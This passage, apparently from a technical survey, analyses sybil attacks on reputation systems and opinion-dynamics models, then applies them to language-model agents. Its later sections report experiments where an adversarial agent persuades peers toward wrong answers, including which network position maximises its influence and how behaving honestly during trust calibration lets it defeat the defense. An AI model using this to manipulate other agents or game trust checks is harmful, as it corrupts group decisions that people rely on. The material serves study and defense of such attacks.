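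The attack fails if new identities receive no restarts. Hopcroft and Sheldon note that restarting only at a fixed set of trusted agents achieves this, but someone has to choose the set. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) avoids the choice by starting every trip at the agent that requests the scores, so a sybil receives restarts only when it requests them itself.

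Liu and colleagues worked out the attacker's best strategy under five methods. The attacker always withdraws its support from honest agents, but its use of sybils varies:

| Method | Best use of sybils |
|---|---|
| PageRank | As many as possible, each in a two-agent loop with the attacker |
| Personalized PageRank | One, in a two-agent loop with the attacker |
| Hitting time, uniform restart | As many as possible, each trusting only the attacker |
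| Personalized hitting time | None |
| Average of all ratings | As many as possible, each giving the attacker the top rating |

They then simulated 500 agents, each of which had dealt with 50 others, and let one agent at a time manipulate the scores. Even a single sybil had a large effect under every method except personalized hitting time. Under personalized PageRank, it raised the attacker's rank by roughly 70 places.

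Liu and colleagues also measured whether honest agents still found good partners, since an attacker's high rank matters less if they do. Each honest agent picked the highest-scoring member of a random 5 percent of the network, and the researchers recorded how often the resulting deals succeeded. The tests used 100 real agents and gave each attacker ten sybils.

Personalized hitting time gave the best results once attackers made up more than 4 percent of the agents in sparse networks, or more than 10 percent in dense ones. With fewer attackers, PageRank and ordinary hitting time were slightly better in sparse networks, and plain averaging was best in dense ones. Averaging did well there because each agent had about 30 raters, each of which had dealt with it eight times. A small team whose agents have all worked with one another may have little reason to propagate trust.

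These simulations assumed that reliable agents are also better at finding reliable partners, which favors methods that pass trust along. An agent that does good work but judges others badly would weaken the result.

Personalized hitting time also protects only the attacker's own score from inflation. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) points out that an attacker can arrange its sybils in a chain, each endorsing the next. If trips reach the attacker with probability p, they reach the first sybil with probability (1 − a)p, the second with (1 − a)²p, and so on. At a = 0.2, the sybils' scores in a long chain total about 4p, four times the attacker's own score. This helps an attacker whose sybils can each receive work or payment.

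### Two impossibility results

A reputation function is sybilproof if no agent can improve its score or rank by creating false identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof. A symmetric function scores agents only by the pattern of ratings, so swapping two agents' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else.

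An attacker can exploit a symmetric trust score, one that depends only on the pattern of ratings, by copying the network. The attacker creates one sybil for every agent and reproduces the agents' ratings of each other among the sybils. The copied network has the same pattern as the original, so the attacker's copy of the top agent must score as high as the top agent itself.

PageRank with a uniform restart is symmetric, but a personalized score is not, because the agent asking for it has a position that a sybil cannot copy. A personalized score can therefore be sybilproof, but the attack on personalized PageRank shows that it isn't always. Traupman also applies the symmetry result to EigenTrust, since all its users see the same scores. However, the copying argument does not apply to EigenTrust, because copies of the pre-trusted agents would receive no restarts, and EigenTrust instead fails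 to be sybilproof because of its loops.

The other result concerns accounting mechanisms, which track how much work agents do for one another and decide whom to help next. A sybil is valuable in itself here because it can receive work and then disappear. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, consider a strong form of transitive trust. Once agent j has done enough work for agent i, i will help any number of newcomers that j reports have worked for j.

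Suppose j has done that work and truthfully reports that n newcomers have helped it. Agent i then does one unit of work for each of them. If j makes the same report about n sybils instead, i must treat them as it treated the newcomers, because the scores don't depend on names and don't change when unconnected identities are added. The amount of work j does is fixed, but the work its sybils receive grows without limit as n increases.

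The theorem also requires that agents never gain by misreporting their dealings. Without that condition, a mechanism could penalize j whenever an agent j recommended received help. Seuken and Parkes show that this penalty stops the attack but also gives j a reason not to recommend honest newcomers.

They also weaken the trust requirement so that i has to help only one newcomer on j's word. A mechanism can then keep the attacker's gains in proportion to the work the attacker does, but some gain from sybils is unavoidable.

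*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) identifies an error in an earlier version of the theorem, from *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011). The 2011 proof used a single sybil and assumed the attack took no work, although the attacker had already worked to earn i's trust. The 2014 proof counts that work. Stannat and colleagues restored the result by adding the condition that creating another sybil does not lower the scores of the first ones. Several existing methods meet this condition.

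Reversing this condition blocks the attack. If everyone whom j recommends must share one fixed amount of trust, adding sybils only splits that amount into smaller shares. Random-walk scores work this way because the shares of trust an agent gives out always add up to 1. The drawback is that honest newcomers also get less trust when the agent recommending them recommends many others.

### Maximum flow, MeritRank and Christiano's protocol

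Maximum-flow methods treat each rating as a pipe of limited capacity and calculate how much trust can pass from one agent to another at the same time. In the three-agent example, with the trust shares as capacities, the planner can send 0.5 to the researcher directly and 0.5 through the critic, for a maximum flow of 1. Routes that go around the loops add nothing because they need pipes that are already full.

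Endorsements within a malicious group cannot raise a member's score above the capacity of the ratings that enter from outside, but every member can reach that full amount. If ratings worth 10 units lead to an attacker, and it endorses 50 sybils at 10 units each, all 50 score 10. Stannat and colleagues note that no sybil scores higher than the attacker, but that the sybils' combined score has no limit.

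Maximum flow also takes a lot of computation in large networks. Liu and colleagues left it out of their experiments because earlier work had found it less informative than PageRank when nobody manipulates the scores.

MeritRank accepts that sybils will gain something and aims to keep the gain within a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned honestly. Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that no reputation system can handle every kind of contribution, do without trusted authorities and fully resist sybils. They therefore settle for partial resistance, using three reductions, or decays:

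- Transitivity decay cuts walks short, as restarts do, so long chains of sybils earn little.
- Connectivity decay multiplies an agent's score by 1 − β if too many of the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediary.
- Epoch decay gives older ratings less weight.

The tests used three years of activity by 2,057 users on the forum of MakerDAO, an online organization behind a digital currency. The simulated attacker was one of the ten users with the highest scores. Transitivity decay and connectivity decay both reduced the attacker's gains, but epoch decay increased them because it gave new ratings more weight and the attacker could keep adding sybils every week. For agents that run for months, discounting old ratings on its own can reward whoever produces new endorsements fastest.

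Connectivity decay distorted the scores less than transitivity decay did. Nasrulin and colleagues measured distortion against the scores without decay, so the comparison does not show which version was more accurate. Connectivity decay can also penalize honest agents. In the three-agent example, every route from the researcher to the critic passes through the planner, so the researcher's score for the critic would fall by a share β. In a team whose messages all go through an orchestrator, the same would happen to every agent's score except the orchestrator's.

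*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol with a guarantee about outcomes. In each period, a user can accept or reject an interaction with a resource, and accepting brings a payoff between −1 and 1. When all users are honest, the protocol does almost as well as if they pooled everything they learned. Adding malicious users does little damage, even if they are a large majority. Users do not need to meet the same resource repeatedly, and its quality may change over time.

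Users can still incur losses under this protection. In the 2014 version of *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, where users interact directly with one another, the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users. The bound holds for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system. The 2016 model, however, relies on users learning from payoffs, which agents don't have when they rate one another's plans before anyone has tried them.

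### Praise without intent to manipulate

Language-model agents might praise one another out of habit or because their instructions tell them to be encouraging. The formula for loops uses only the ratings, regardless of the motive behind them, so it applies to these agents too. Traupman also disregards motive, using "honesty" to mean the probability of acceptable performance, whether failures come from malice or incompetence.

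Suppose the planner and the critic get into the habit of praising only each other, while the researcher's work stays as good as before. With a = 0.2 and a uniform restart, the scores change as follows:

| Score | Planner | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, original ratings | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.220 |
| PageRank, mutual praise | 0.481 | 0.067 | 0.452 |
| Hitting time, original ratings | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.686 |
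| Hitting time, mutual praise | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.813 |

The researcher drops from first place to last under both methods. Hitting time excludes the effect of the critic's own praise on the critic's score, but it still counts the planner's praise of the critic as an independent rating.

Treating the pair as one unit would solve this. Hopcroft and Sheldon extend their results to groups, and the chance of reaching at least one member of a group does not depend on the ratings its members give. For the planner and the critic, that chance is 0.933 both before and after they start praising each other. However, it is hard to know which agents to group together, and we cannot tell from a combined score which member of the pair deserves the trust.

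The sybil results also apply when one agent can start others. An orchestrator that starts 20 helpers and truthfully recommends them all produces the same pattern of ratings as an attacker with 20 sybils. Any rule that uses only this pattern must treat the two cases alike. If it divides the orchestrator's trust among the helpers, each helper's score depends partly on how many others the orchestrator happened to start.

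Defenses that rely on incentives carry over less well. Liu and colleagues argue that a system using personalized hitting time should attract few manipulators, because manipulation gains them almost nothing. Reducing that gain will not change the behavior of agents that were never trying to raise their scores.

Discarding ratings works whatever the raters' motive. Seuken and Parkes analyze a rule called Drop-Edge, under which an agent choosing whom to help ignores all reports made by the current candidates. An orchestrator choosing between the planner and the critic would ignore their praise for each other, along with anything accurate they had reported about the researcher. If the critic were the only candidate, the planner's habitual praise for it would count again.

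## Opinion dynamics and the measurement of influence

A trust matrix can also describe how agents weigh each other's opinions. If the planner gives half its trust to the researcher and half to the critic, its next opinion might fall halfway between theirs. Models of opinion dynamics apply this kind of averaging to every agent in each round. In these models, an agent's influence weight is the share of the group's final opinion that comes from its starting opinion.

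### The DeGroot model

In the DeGroot model, every agent replaces its opinion in each round with a weighted average of the opinions it hears:

x(t + 1) = Wx(t).

Here x(t) lists the agents' opinions after t rounds, and W is the trust matrix, whose entries are the weights each agent gives to each opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the model to the social psychologist John French, who used a special case in 1956 to measure power within groups. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the general version in 1974 as a way for experts to combine their probability estimates.

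Suppose the planner starts at 40 servers, the researcher at 50 and the critic at 30, and each weights the three numbers according to the matrix from the earlier example.

| Round | Planner | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 6 | 41.25 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 42.19 | 41.88 | 41.88 |
| Limit | 42 | 42 | 42 |

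The critic jumps from 30 to 50 in the first round because it gives all its weight to the researcher's opinion and none to its own. The group still settles on 42, which is 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 30. These weights are the trust scores that the random walk produced without restarts.

They match because the scores satisfy s = sW. One round of averaging changes the opinions from x to Wx, but sWx = sx, so the average weighted by s stays the same, at 42 in every row of the table. Once the agents agree, their common opinion must equal that average. French called these scores social power. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, three agents are connected in a line, and each gives equal weight to itself and its neighbors. The middle agent has a social power of 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each.

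Whether the agents reach consensus depends on who listens to whom, not on the exact weights. A group is closed if chains of listening connect all its members to one another and none of them listens to anyone outside. The agents reach consensus from every set of starting opinions if there is exactly one closed group and the lengths of its loops have no common divisor above 1. Agents outside that group adopt its opinion and have zero influence weight.

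Two closed groups can each settle on their own opinion. Two agents that listen only to each other swap opinions forever. If every agent gives some weight to its own last opinion, the swapping dies out, because each agent then has a loop of length one.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

The DeGroot model makes agreement too easy to reach. Proskurnikov and Tempo quote the psychologist Robert Abelson, who wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division out of such models. One answer is that people keep some attachment to the opinion they started with. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds this attachment, called stubbornness. If every agent has the same stubbornness a, the model is

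x(t + 1) = (1 − a)Wx(t) + as,

where s now lists the starting opinions. In each round, an agent gives weight 1 − a to what it hears and weight a to its starting opinion. The opinions converge for much the same reason as EigenTrust scores do.

Once the opinions stop changing, x = (1 − a)Wx + as. Solving for x gives

x = Vs, with V = a(I − (1 − a)W)⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of opinions unchanged. Each row of V shows how one agent's final opinion divides among the starting opinions. For the three agents with a = 0.2:

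| Final opinion of | Weight of planner's start | Weight of researcher's start | Weight of critic's start | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.189 | 41.5 |
| Researcher | 0.377 | 0.472 | 0.151 | 43.2 |
| Critic | 0.302 | 0.377 | 0.321 | 40.6 |
| Average | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.220 | 41.8 |

The agents move closer together but never agree. An agent's influence weight is now its column average, which is the share of the group's average final opinion that comes from that agent's initial opinion.

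The inverse equals the same kind of infinite sum as the EigenTrust scores, so each trip round a loop again counts for less:

V = a[I + (1 − a)W + (1 − a)²W² + …].

The Wᵏ term covers all routes of k listening steps. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, interprets such an inverse as the combined effect of all the paths an opinion can take.

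For example, the planner's starting opinion has a weight of 0.472 in its final opinion. The planner's stubbornness contributes 0.2 of this directly. One trip around the loop through the researcher adds 0.2 × 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.064, and one trip around the loop through all three agents adds 0.2 × 0.8³ × 0.5 = 0.051. Further trips around the loops add the rest. So more than half of the weight comes from the planner hearing its own opinion back from the others.

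### Why influence weights equal PageRank

The column averages 0.384, 0.396 and 0.220 are also the PageRank scores for a uniform restart with a = 0.2. This holds for any number of agents, n, as a short proof shows. Let c be the list of column averages and **1** a list of n ones. Then

c = (1/n)Vᵀ**1** = (a/n)(I − (1 − a)Wᵀ)⁻¹**1**.

Multiplying both sides by I − (1 − a)Wᵀ and rearranging gives

c = (1 − a)Wᵀc + (a/n)**1**.

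This is the PageRank equation with a uniform restart, and it has only one solution. The restart probability equals the stubbornness. When the random walker restarts, the chain of who listened to whom ends at some agent's starting opinion.

EigenTrust scores similarly give the weight of each starting opinion in the pre-trusted agents' final opinions, averaged according to each of those agents' share of the restarts. If the planner is the only pre-trusted agent, the scores are 0.472, 0.340 and 0.189, which form the planner's row of V.

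The influence weights approach the DeGroot weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 as *a* falls toward zero, and one third each as *a* rises toward 1, because each agent then mostly keeps its own opinion. At *a* = 0.5, the weights are 0.359, 0.385 and 0.256.

The influence measure is older than PageRank. The matrix V appeared in 1990, Friedkin proposed its column averages as a measure of importance in 1991, and Google's founders described PageRank in 1998. In *Two Steps to Obfuscation*, Friedkin and Johnsen (2018) turn their formula into the 1998 PageRank formula by renaming its symbols in two steps. The 1998 formula gives the column sums of V, and the later version of PageRank divides them by n to give the averages.

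Friedkin derived his formula from a model of how people influence one another, whereas Friedkin and Johnsen describe PageRank as "an intuitive hop" to a similar measure. Friedkin's measure can also leave out each agent's effect on itself and average only its effects on others. For the three agents, this gives 0.340, 0.358 and 0.170, which are no longer PageRank scores.

### When a score measures influence

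If the three agents listen in proportion to W and are equally stubborn, the scores predict that raising the planner's starting opinion from 40 to 50 servers would raise the group's average final opinion by 0.384 × 10, or about 3.8 servers.

The prediction fails if the matrix measures something other than how much weight agents give one another's views. The shares in the example came from counts of satisfactory and unsatisfactory dealings, and an agent may rate a colleague highly without adopting its views. Pappu and colleagues found that teams did not simply follow a member they had been told was the expert. A score based on ratings is therefore only a guess about influence until someone checks how the agents respond to one another.

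The matrix also leaves out stubbornness, which affects influence just as much. Suppose the critic's stubbornness rises to 0.8 while the other two stay at 0.2. The influence weights become:

| Stubbornness of planner, researcher, critic | Planner | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.220 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.212 | 0.182 | 0.606 |

The critic goes from the least influential agent to the most influential, although the other agents give its opinions no more weight than before. Its PageRank score stays at 0.220. Boudourides notes more generally that no score computed from W alone can reflect such changes.

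In the debate protocol that Batra and colleagues used, each agent rereads its own last answer, so a realistic matrix would have every agent give some weight w to its own last opinion. If w is the same for all agents and the remaining weight is divided as before, the DeGroot weights do not change. The Friedkin–Johnsen weights change as if the stubbornness had risen from a to a/(1 − (1 − a)w). With a = 0.2 and w = 0.5, the stubbornness rises to one third, and the weights become 0.373, 0.392 and 0.235.

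The identity also applies only to averaging. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that a centrality measure (a score of a node's importance) suits a social process only if it was derived from that process. Contagion differs from averaging because a single contact can pass on an infection. Iannelli, Mariani and Sokolov (2018), in *Influencers identification in complex networks through reaction-diffusion dynamics*, simulated epidemics on networks and found that PageRank was always worse than a count of each node's links at finding the best spreaders. If agents adopt a claim outright the first time they see it, PageRank may be a poor guide to who spreads it.

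In the averaging model, the loops that inflate trust scores also increase influence. When the critic switched from trusting the researcher to trusting the planner, its PageRank score rose from 0.220 to 0.259. If trusting an agent means listening to it, the critic now listens to an agent whose opinion already contains part of the critic's own, so the critic stays closer to its starting opinion. The weight of that starting opinion rises from 0.189 to 0.222 in the planner's final opinion and from 0.151 to 0.178 in the researcher's. The higher PageRank score therefore correctly describes the critic's influence, although it would be misleading as a measure of trust.

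Hitting time also has a counterpart in opinion dynamics. Boudourides measures an agent's influence by fixing its opinion at 1, starting all the others at 0, and recording where they end up. If the planner's opinion is fixed and the others have a stubbornness of 0.2, the researcher ends at 0.8 and the critic at 0.64. The average of these and the planner's own 1 is 0.813, which is also the planner's hitting-time reputation. This average always equals the hitting-time reputation under equal stubbornness, because each agent's final opinion is the chance that a walk from it reaches the fixed agent before restarting.

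### Influence and accuracy

Influence weights, like trust scores, do not show who was right, because V depends on W and stubbornness but not on the opinions.

The influence weights affect how accurate the group can be. Suppose all three agents make independent errors with the same standard deviation and no shared bias. The standard deviation of their consensus error in the DeGroot model is then √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.6 times that of a single agent. Equal weights would lower this to 0.58. The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would be ideal only if the critic's errors had twice the variance of the others'.

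*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves that when agents in a large group average independent, noisy information, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero as the group grows. If one agent keeps a weight of 0.4, the typical error of the consensus never falls below 0.4 times that agent's own typical error, even with a million others. A prominent group can block learning in the same way. The paper also finds that the speed of consensus is unrelated to whether the group reaches the truth, so quick agreement is not a sign of accuracy.

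### One stubborn agent

In the DeGroot model, a single agent that never changes its mind can bring a whole group to its own opinion. For example, if the critic stays at 30 servers whatever it hears, while the planner and the researcher listen as before and have no stubbornness, both can end up at 30.

| Round | Planner | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
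| 4 | 32.5 | 35 | 30 |
| 6 | 31.25 | 32.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 30.31 | 30.63 | 30 |
| Limit | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The critic's influence weight has risen from 0.2 to 1. A lone stubborn agent's weight rises to 1 in any group where all the other agents are wholly open and each listens to it, directly or through a chain of others. This happens because the largest gap between its opinion and any other agent's keeps shrinking. Averaging can never increase that gap, and once enough rounds have passed for the stubborn opinion to travel the longest chain, every agent's opinion includes at least some fixed share of it. The gap therefore shrinks by at least that share each time that many rounds pass. In the example, both gaps halve every two rounds.

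If wholly stubborn agents disagree, consensus is impossible. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the example of an open agent that gives equal weight to its own opinion and to those of two stubborn agents. Its opinion ends halfway between theirs, wherever it started.

Whether a stubborn agent completely captures the group depends more on how open the others are than on how stubborn that agent is. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* points out that only agents with some stubbornness have any influence weight in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If the critic's stubbornness were 0.01 and the others' were zero, the group would still end at 30 servers, but more slowly. If the critic never moves but the other two have a stubbornness of 0.2, the planner ends at 35.3 servers and the researcher at 38.2.

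*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) repeats an example from Friedkin and Johnsen that shows the same contrast. Four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third listens only to himself. With pure averaging, everyone would end at 75. If each person's stubbornness equals the weight he gives his own opinion (between 0.21 and 0.29 for the other three), they end at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

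### Hardening positions

So far, each agent's listening weights have stayed fixed. Hegselmann and Krause also consider agents whose positions harden over time. In their example, one agent never changes its opinion, and a second gives it less and less weight. The second agent still ends up agreeing with the first if that weight is 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, but moves only halfway toward the first agent's opinion if the weight is 1/t².

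Each round multiplies the gap between the listener's opinion and the stubborn agent's by 1 minus the current weight. With weights of 1/t, the gap shrinks to zero in the long run, but with weights of 1/t², half of it remains. A listener that always gives a stubborn agent some weight may therefore never fully adopt its opinion. The first few rounds also matter far more than later ones. With weights of 1/t², the first round alone closes a quarter of the original gap.

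### Bounded confidence

In a bounded-confidence model, agents give weight only to opinions close to their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each agent takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own, including its own. Each round is still a DeGroot average, but the matrix W now depends on the current opinions.

Opinions in this model always stop changing after a finite number of rounds. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) explains that any two agents then either hold the same opinion or are more than ε apart. If the opinions are single numbers, a gap wider than ε between neighboring opinions can never close, because no agent on one side listens to any agent on the other. Groups of up to four agents reach consensus if and only if their starting opinions have no such gap. Groups of five or more can split even if they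 start without one.

The three agents show what this does to influence weights. Let ε be 10 servers, with the planner starting at 40 and the researcher at 50. The result depends on where the critic starts:

| Critic's start | Planner's end | Researcher's end | Critic's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 29 | 45 | 45 | 29 |

Lowering the critic's initial opinion from 31 to 30 servers lowers the others' final opinion by about 0.3 servers, as if the critic had an influence weight of 0.28. Lowering it again, to 29, raises their final opinion by 5 servers, so no fixed weight can describe both effects. At 29, the critic is 11 servers away from the planner and no other agent takes its opinion into account, so it would have no influence even if it were wholly stubborn.

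We can still calculate weights for a single run by multiplying together the matrices from each round. When the critic starts at 30, the planner's weight is 0.44 and the other two have 0.28 each. The planner has the largest weight because its opinion lies in the middle and both other agents take it into account. If the researcher had started at 40 and the planner at 50, the researcher would have had the weight of 0.44. These weights reflect each agent's position in one conversation, so an agent's weight may be quite different in the next.

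The outcome for larger groups also depends heavily on ε. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 simulated agents at random opinions between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01 they ended with 38 different opinions, with 0.15 they formed two camps, and with 0.25 they agreed. This suggests that wider confidence steadily reduces the number of camps, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* reports a less regular pattern for 100 agents that began with the same opinions each time:

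| ε | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final number of camps | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Hegselmann (2023) writes in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* that the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", not smooth as the 2002 analysis wrongly suggested. A small error in estimating ε could therefore lead an analyst to place an agent in the wrong camp and credit it with influence over agents that never listened to it.

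## Whether language-model agents follow opinion dynamics models

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an influence weight has an exact meaning because every agent updates its opinion by averaging. Two studies disagree on whether language-model agents do this. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches recorded discussions and correctly predicts where in a network an attacker does the most damage. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found that agents often don't average, and that the shape of the network has almost no effect on the group's final opinions.

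### Fits to ten-round discussions

Abedini and colleagues had groups of four, six or eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions. Half the questions tested common sense, and the other half asked which software tool suited a request. Each agent first answered alone and then exchanged messages with its neighbors for ten rounds. In every round it reported a probability for each of the five options. One agent was an attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer as if it were its own view.

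The agents never saw the equations. The researchers chose the parameters afterward to match each discussion and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the reported probabilities that the model accounts for. In a harder test, they fitted the parameters to rounds 0 to 7 only and predicted rounds 8 to 10. The common-sense questions gave these results:

| Model | R², all rounds | R², predicted rounds 8–10 |
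|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 | 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 | 0.927 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 | 0.857 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 | 0.772 |

The tool questions gave similar figures. With them included, the figures range from 0.85 to 0.98 for the fit and from 0.77 to 0.97 for the predictions. The typical error was four or five percentage points for the best-fitting models and about 14 for Ministral, the smallest model.

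A model can have a high R² while explaining little about how opinions change. Suppose the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across agents, options and questions, but typically change by only 0.05 from one round to the next. A forecast of no change then has an R² of 1 − 0.05²/0.3² ≈ 0.97. Abedini and colleagues note that discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting rounds 8 to 10 is fairly easy. The fit to all rounds is better evidence because it includes the early rounds, when most persuasion happens.

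### The position of a stubborn agent

Abedini and colleagues also derive formulas for the influence weight of an attacker that never changes its mind. They depend on the peer pull ψ, which is the weight that an agent's settled opinion gives to what it hears. The rest goes to its own starting opinion. For an agent with stubbornness a that gives weight w to its own last opinion,

ψ = 1 − a/(1 − (1 − a)w),

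so a = 0.2 and w = 0 give a peer pull of 0.8. The formulas also use q, the share of attention that an agent gives to the attacker when it hears others as well.

- **Attacker at the hub of a star:** The other agents hear nobody else, so the attacker's share of each one's final opinion is ψ.
- **Fully connected group:** Each honest agent hears the attacker directly and also hears honest agents that the attacker has already influenced. The attacker's share x satisfies x = ψ[q + (1 − q)x], which gives x = ψq/(1 − ψ(1 − q)).
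- **Attacker at the edge of a star:** The attacker reaches the others only through the hub. Its share of the hub's opinion is h = ψq/(1 − ψ²(1 − q)), and its share of every other edge agent's opinion is ψh.

The group average also includes the attacker's opinion. The formulas give the shares below for six agents that pay equal attention to all neighbors (q = 0.2), with a peer pull of 0.8 chosen for illustration. The last column shows the attack success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured in groups of six, averaged over models and conditions.

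| Attacker's position | Share of each honest agent's opinion | Share of group average | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Edge | 0.33 (hub), 0.26 (others) | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The shares and the success rates measure different things. A share measures how far the attacker moves the group's average opinion, which includes the attacker's own. The success rate is the fraction of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without the attacker.

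Suppose every honest agent in the fully connected group starts out 90 percent sure of the right answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other four answers. If the attacker puts 100 percent on one wrong answer, each honest agent ends with 50 percent on the right answer and 46 percent on the attacker's. The attacker's success rate is zero, even though its share of the group average is 0.54. If the honest agents had started out 70 percent sure, they would have ended with 39 percent on the right answer and 49 percent on the attacker's, and the success rate would have been 100 percent with the attacker's share unchanged.

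The measured rates follow the predicted order, but this is weak evidence for averaging in particular. When the attacker is the hub, the honest agents receive messages only from the attacker, so most theories of persuasion would predict the same order.

The formulas also predict that as a group grows from four agents to eight, the attacker's share falls from 0.68 to 0.44 when all agents are connected to one another and from 0.55 to 0.31 when the attacker is at the edge, but only from 0.85 to 0.83 when the attacker is at the hub. In the experiments, larger groups generally resisted the attacker better, and extra agents helped least when the attacker was at the hub.

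### Trust weights as a defense

Lowering q reduces the attacker's influence everywhere except at the hub. In the fully connected example, cutting q from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the attacker's share of the group average from 0.54 to 0.31.

Abedini and colleagues had a central operator give each agent ten warm-up questions with known answers. The operator squared each agent's accuracy to get a trust weight, so 80 percent accuracy gave 0.64, and attached that weight to the agent's messages. Recipients had instructions to follow the most trusted agents rather than the majority. Another version started every agent at 0.5 and updated the weights after a random fifth of the main questions. The table shows the attack success rates.

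| Attacker and defense | Ministral | Qwen3 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defense | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary attacker, updates only | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up only | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Attacker honest in warm-up, warm-up only | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Attacker honest in warm-up, warm-up and updates | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

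The trust weights came directly from accuracy, with no propagation between agents, and they worked well while the attacker's accuracy stayed the same. But the instructions gave trusted agents more influence, so an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly became far more persuasive. With GPT-OSS, the defense raised the attacker's success rate from 9 to 95 percent. Continuing to update the weights lowered it to 15 percent, which is still worse than having no defense.

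### The update rule in single exchanges

Dhayalkar measured how a model changes its opinion in a single exchange. The chat history made it look as if the model had already stated, for example, 50 percent confidence in a claim. A message then gave another participant's estimate, such as 80 percent, and the model updated its own. Dhayalkar calculated the updated estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to every possible two-digit answer, which avoided the randomness of a single reply.

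The experiment tested every combination of seven starting opinions, seven peer opinions, four ways of wording the message and 45 claims, split equally among true, false and uncertain. Including control runs with no peer message, it produced 73,080 measurements across eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

The realized weight of the peer's opinion is

λ = (new opinion − old opinion)/(peer's opinion − old opinion).

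A model that moves from 50 to 65 percent after a peer states 80 percent gives the peer's opinion a weight of 0.5. Moving to 85 percent would give a weight of 1.17, and moving to 45 percent would give −0.17. A weighted average of the two opinions allows only weights between 0 and 1.

| Model | Updates outside the range of the two opinions | Outside the range and against the model's own drift | Updates away from the peer |
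|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

A model's own drift is how its answer changes when it reconsiders without input from a peer. For every model except the smallest, most updates outside the range followed this drift. With Llama, only about one in eleven went against it. The models may therefore have been moving toward their own estimates, since the 50 percent in the chat history was never theirs.

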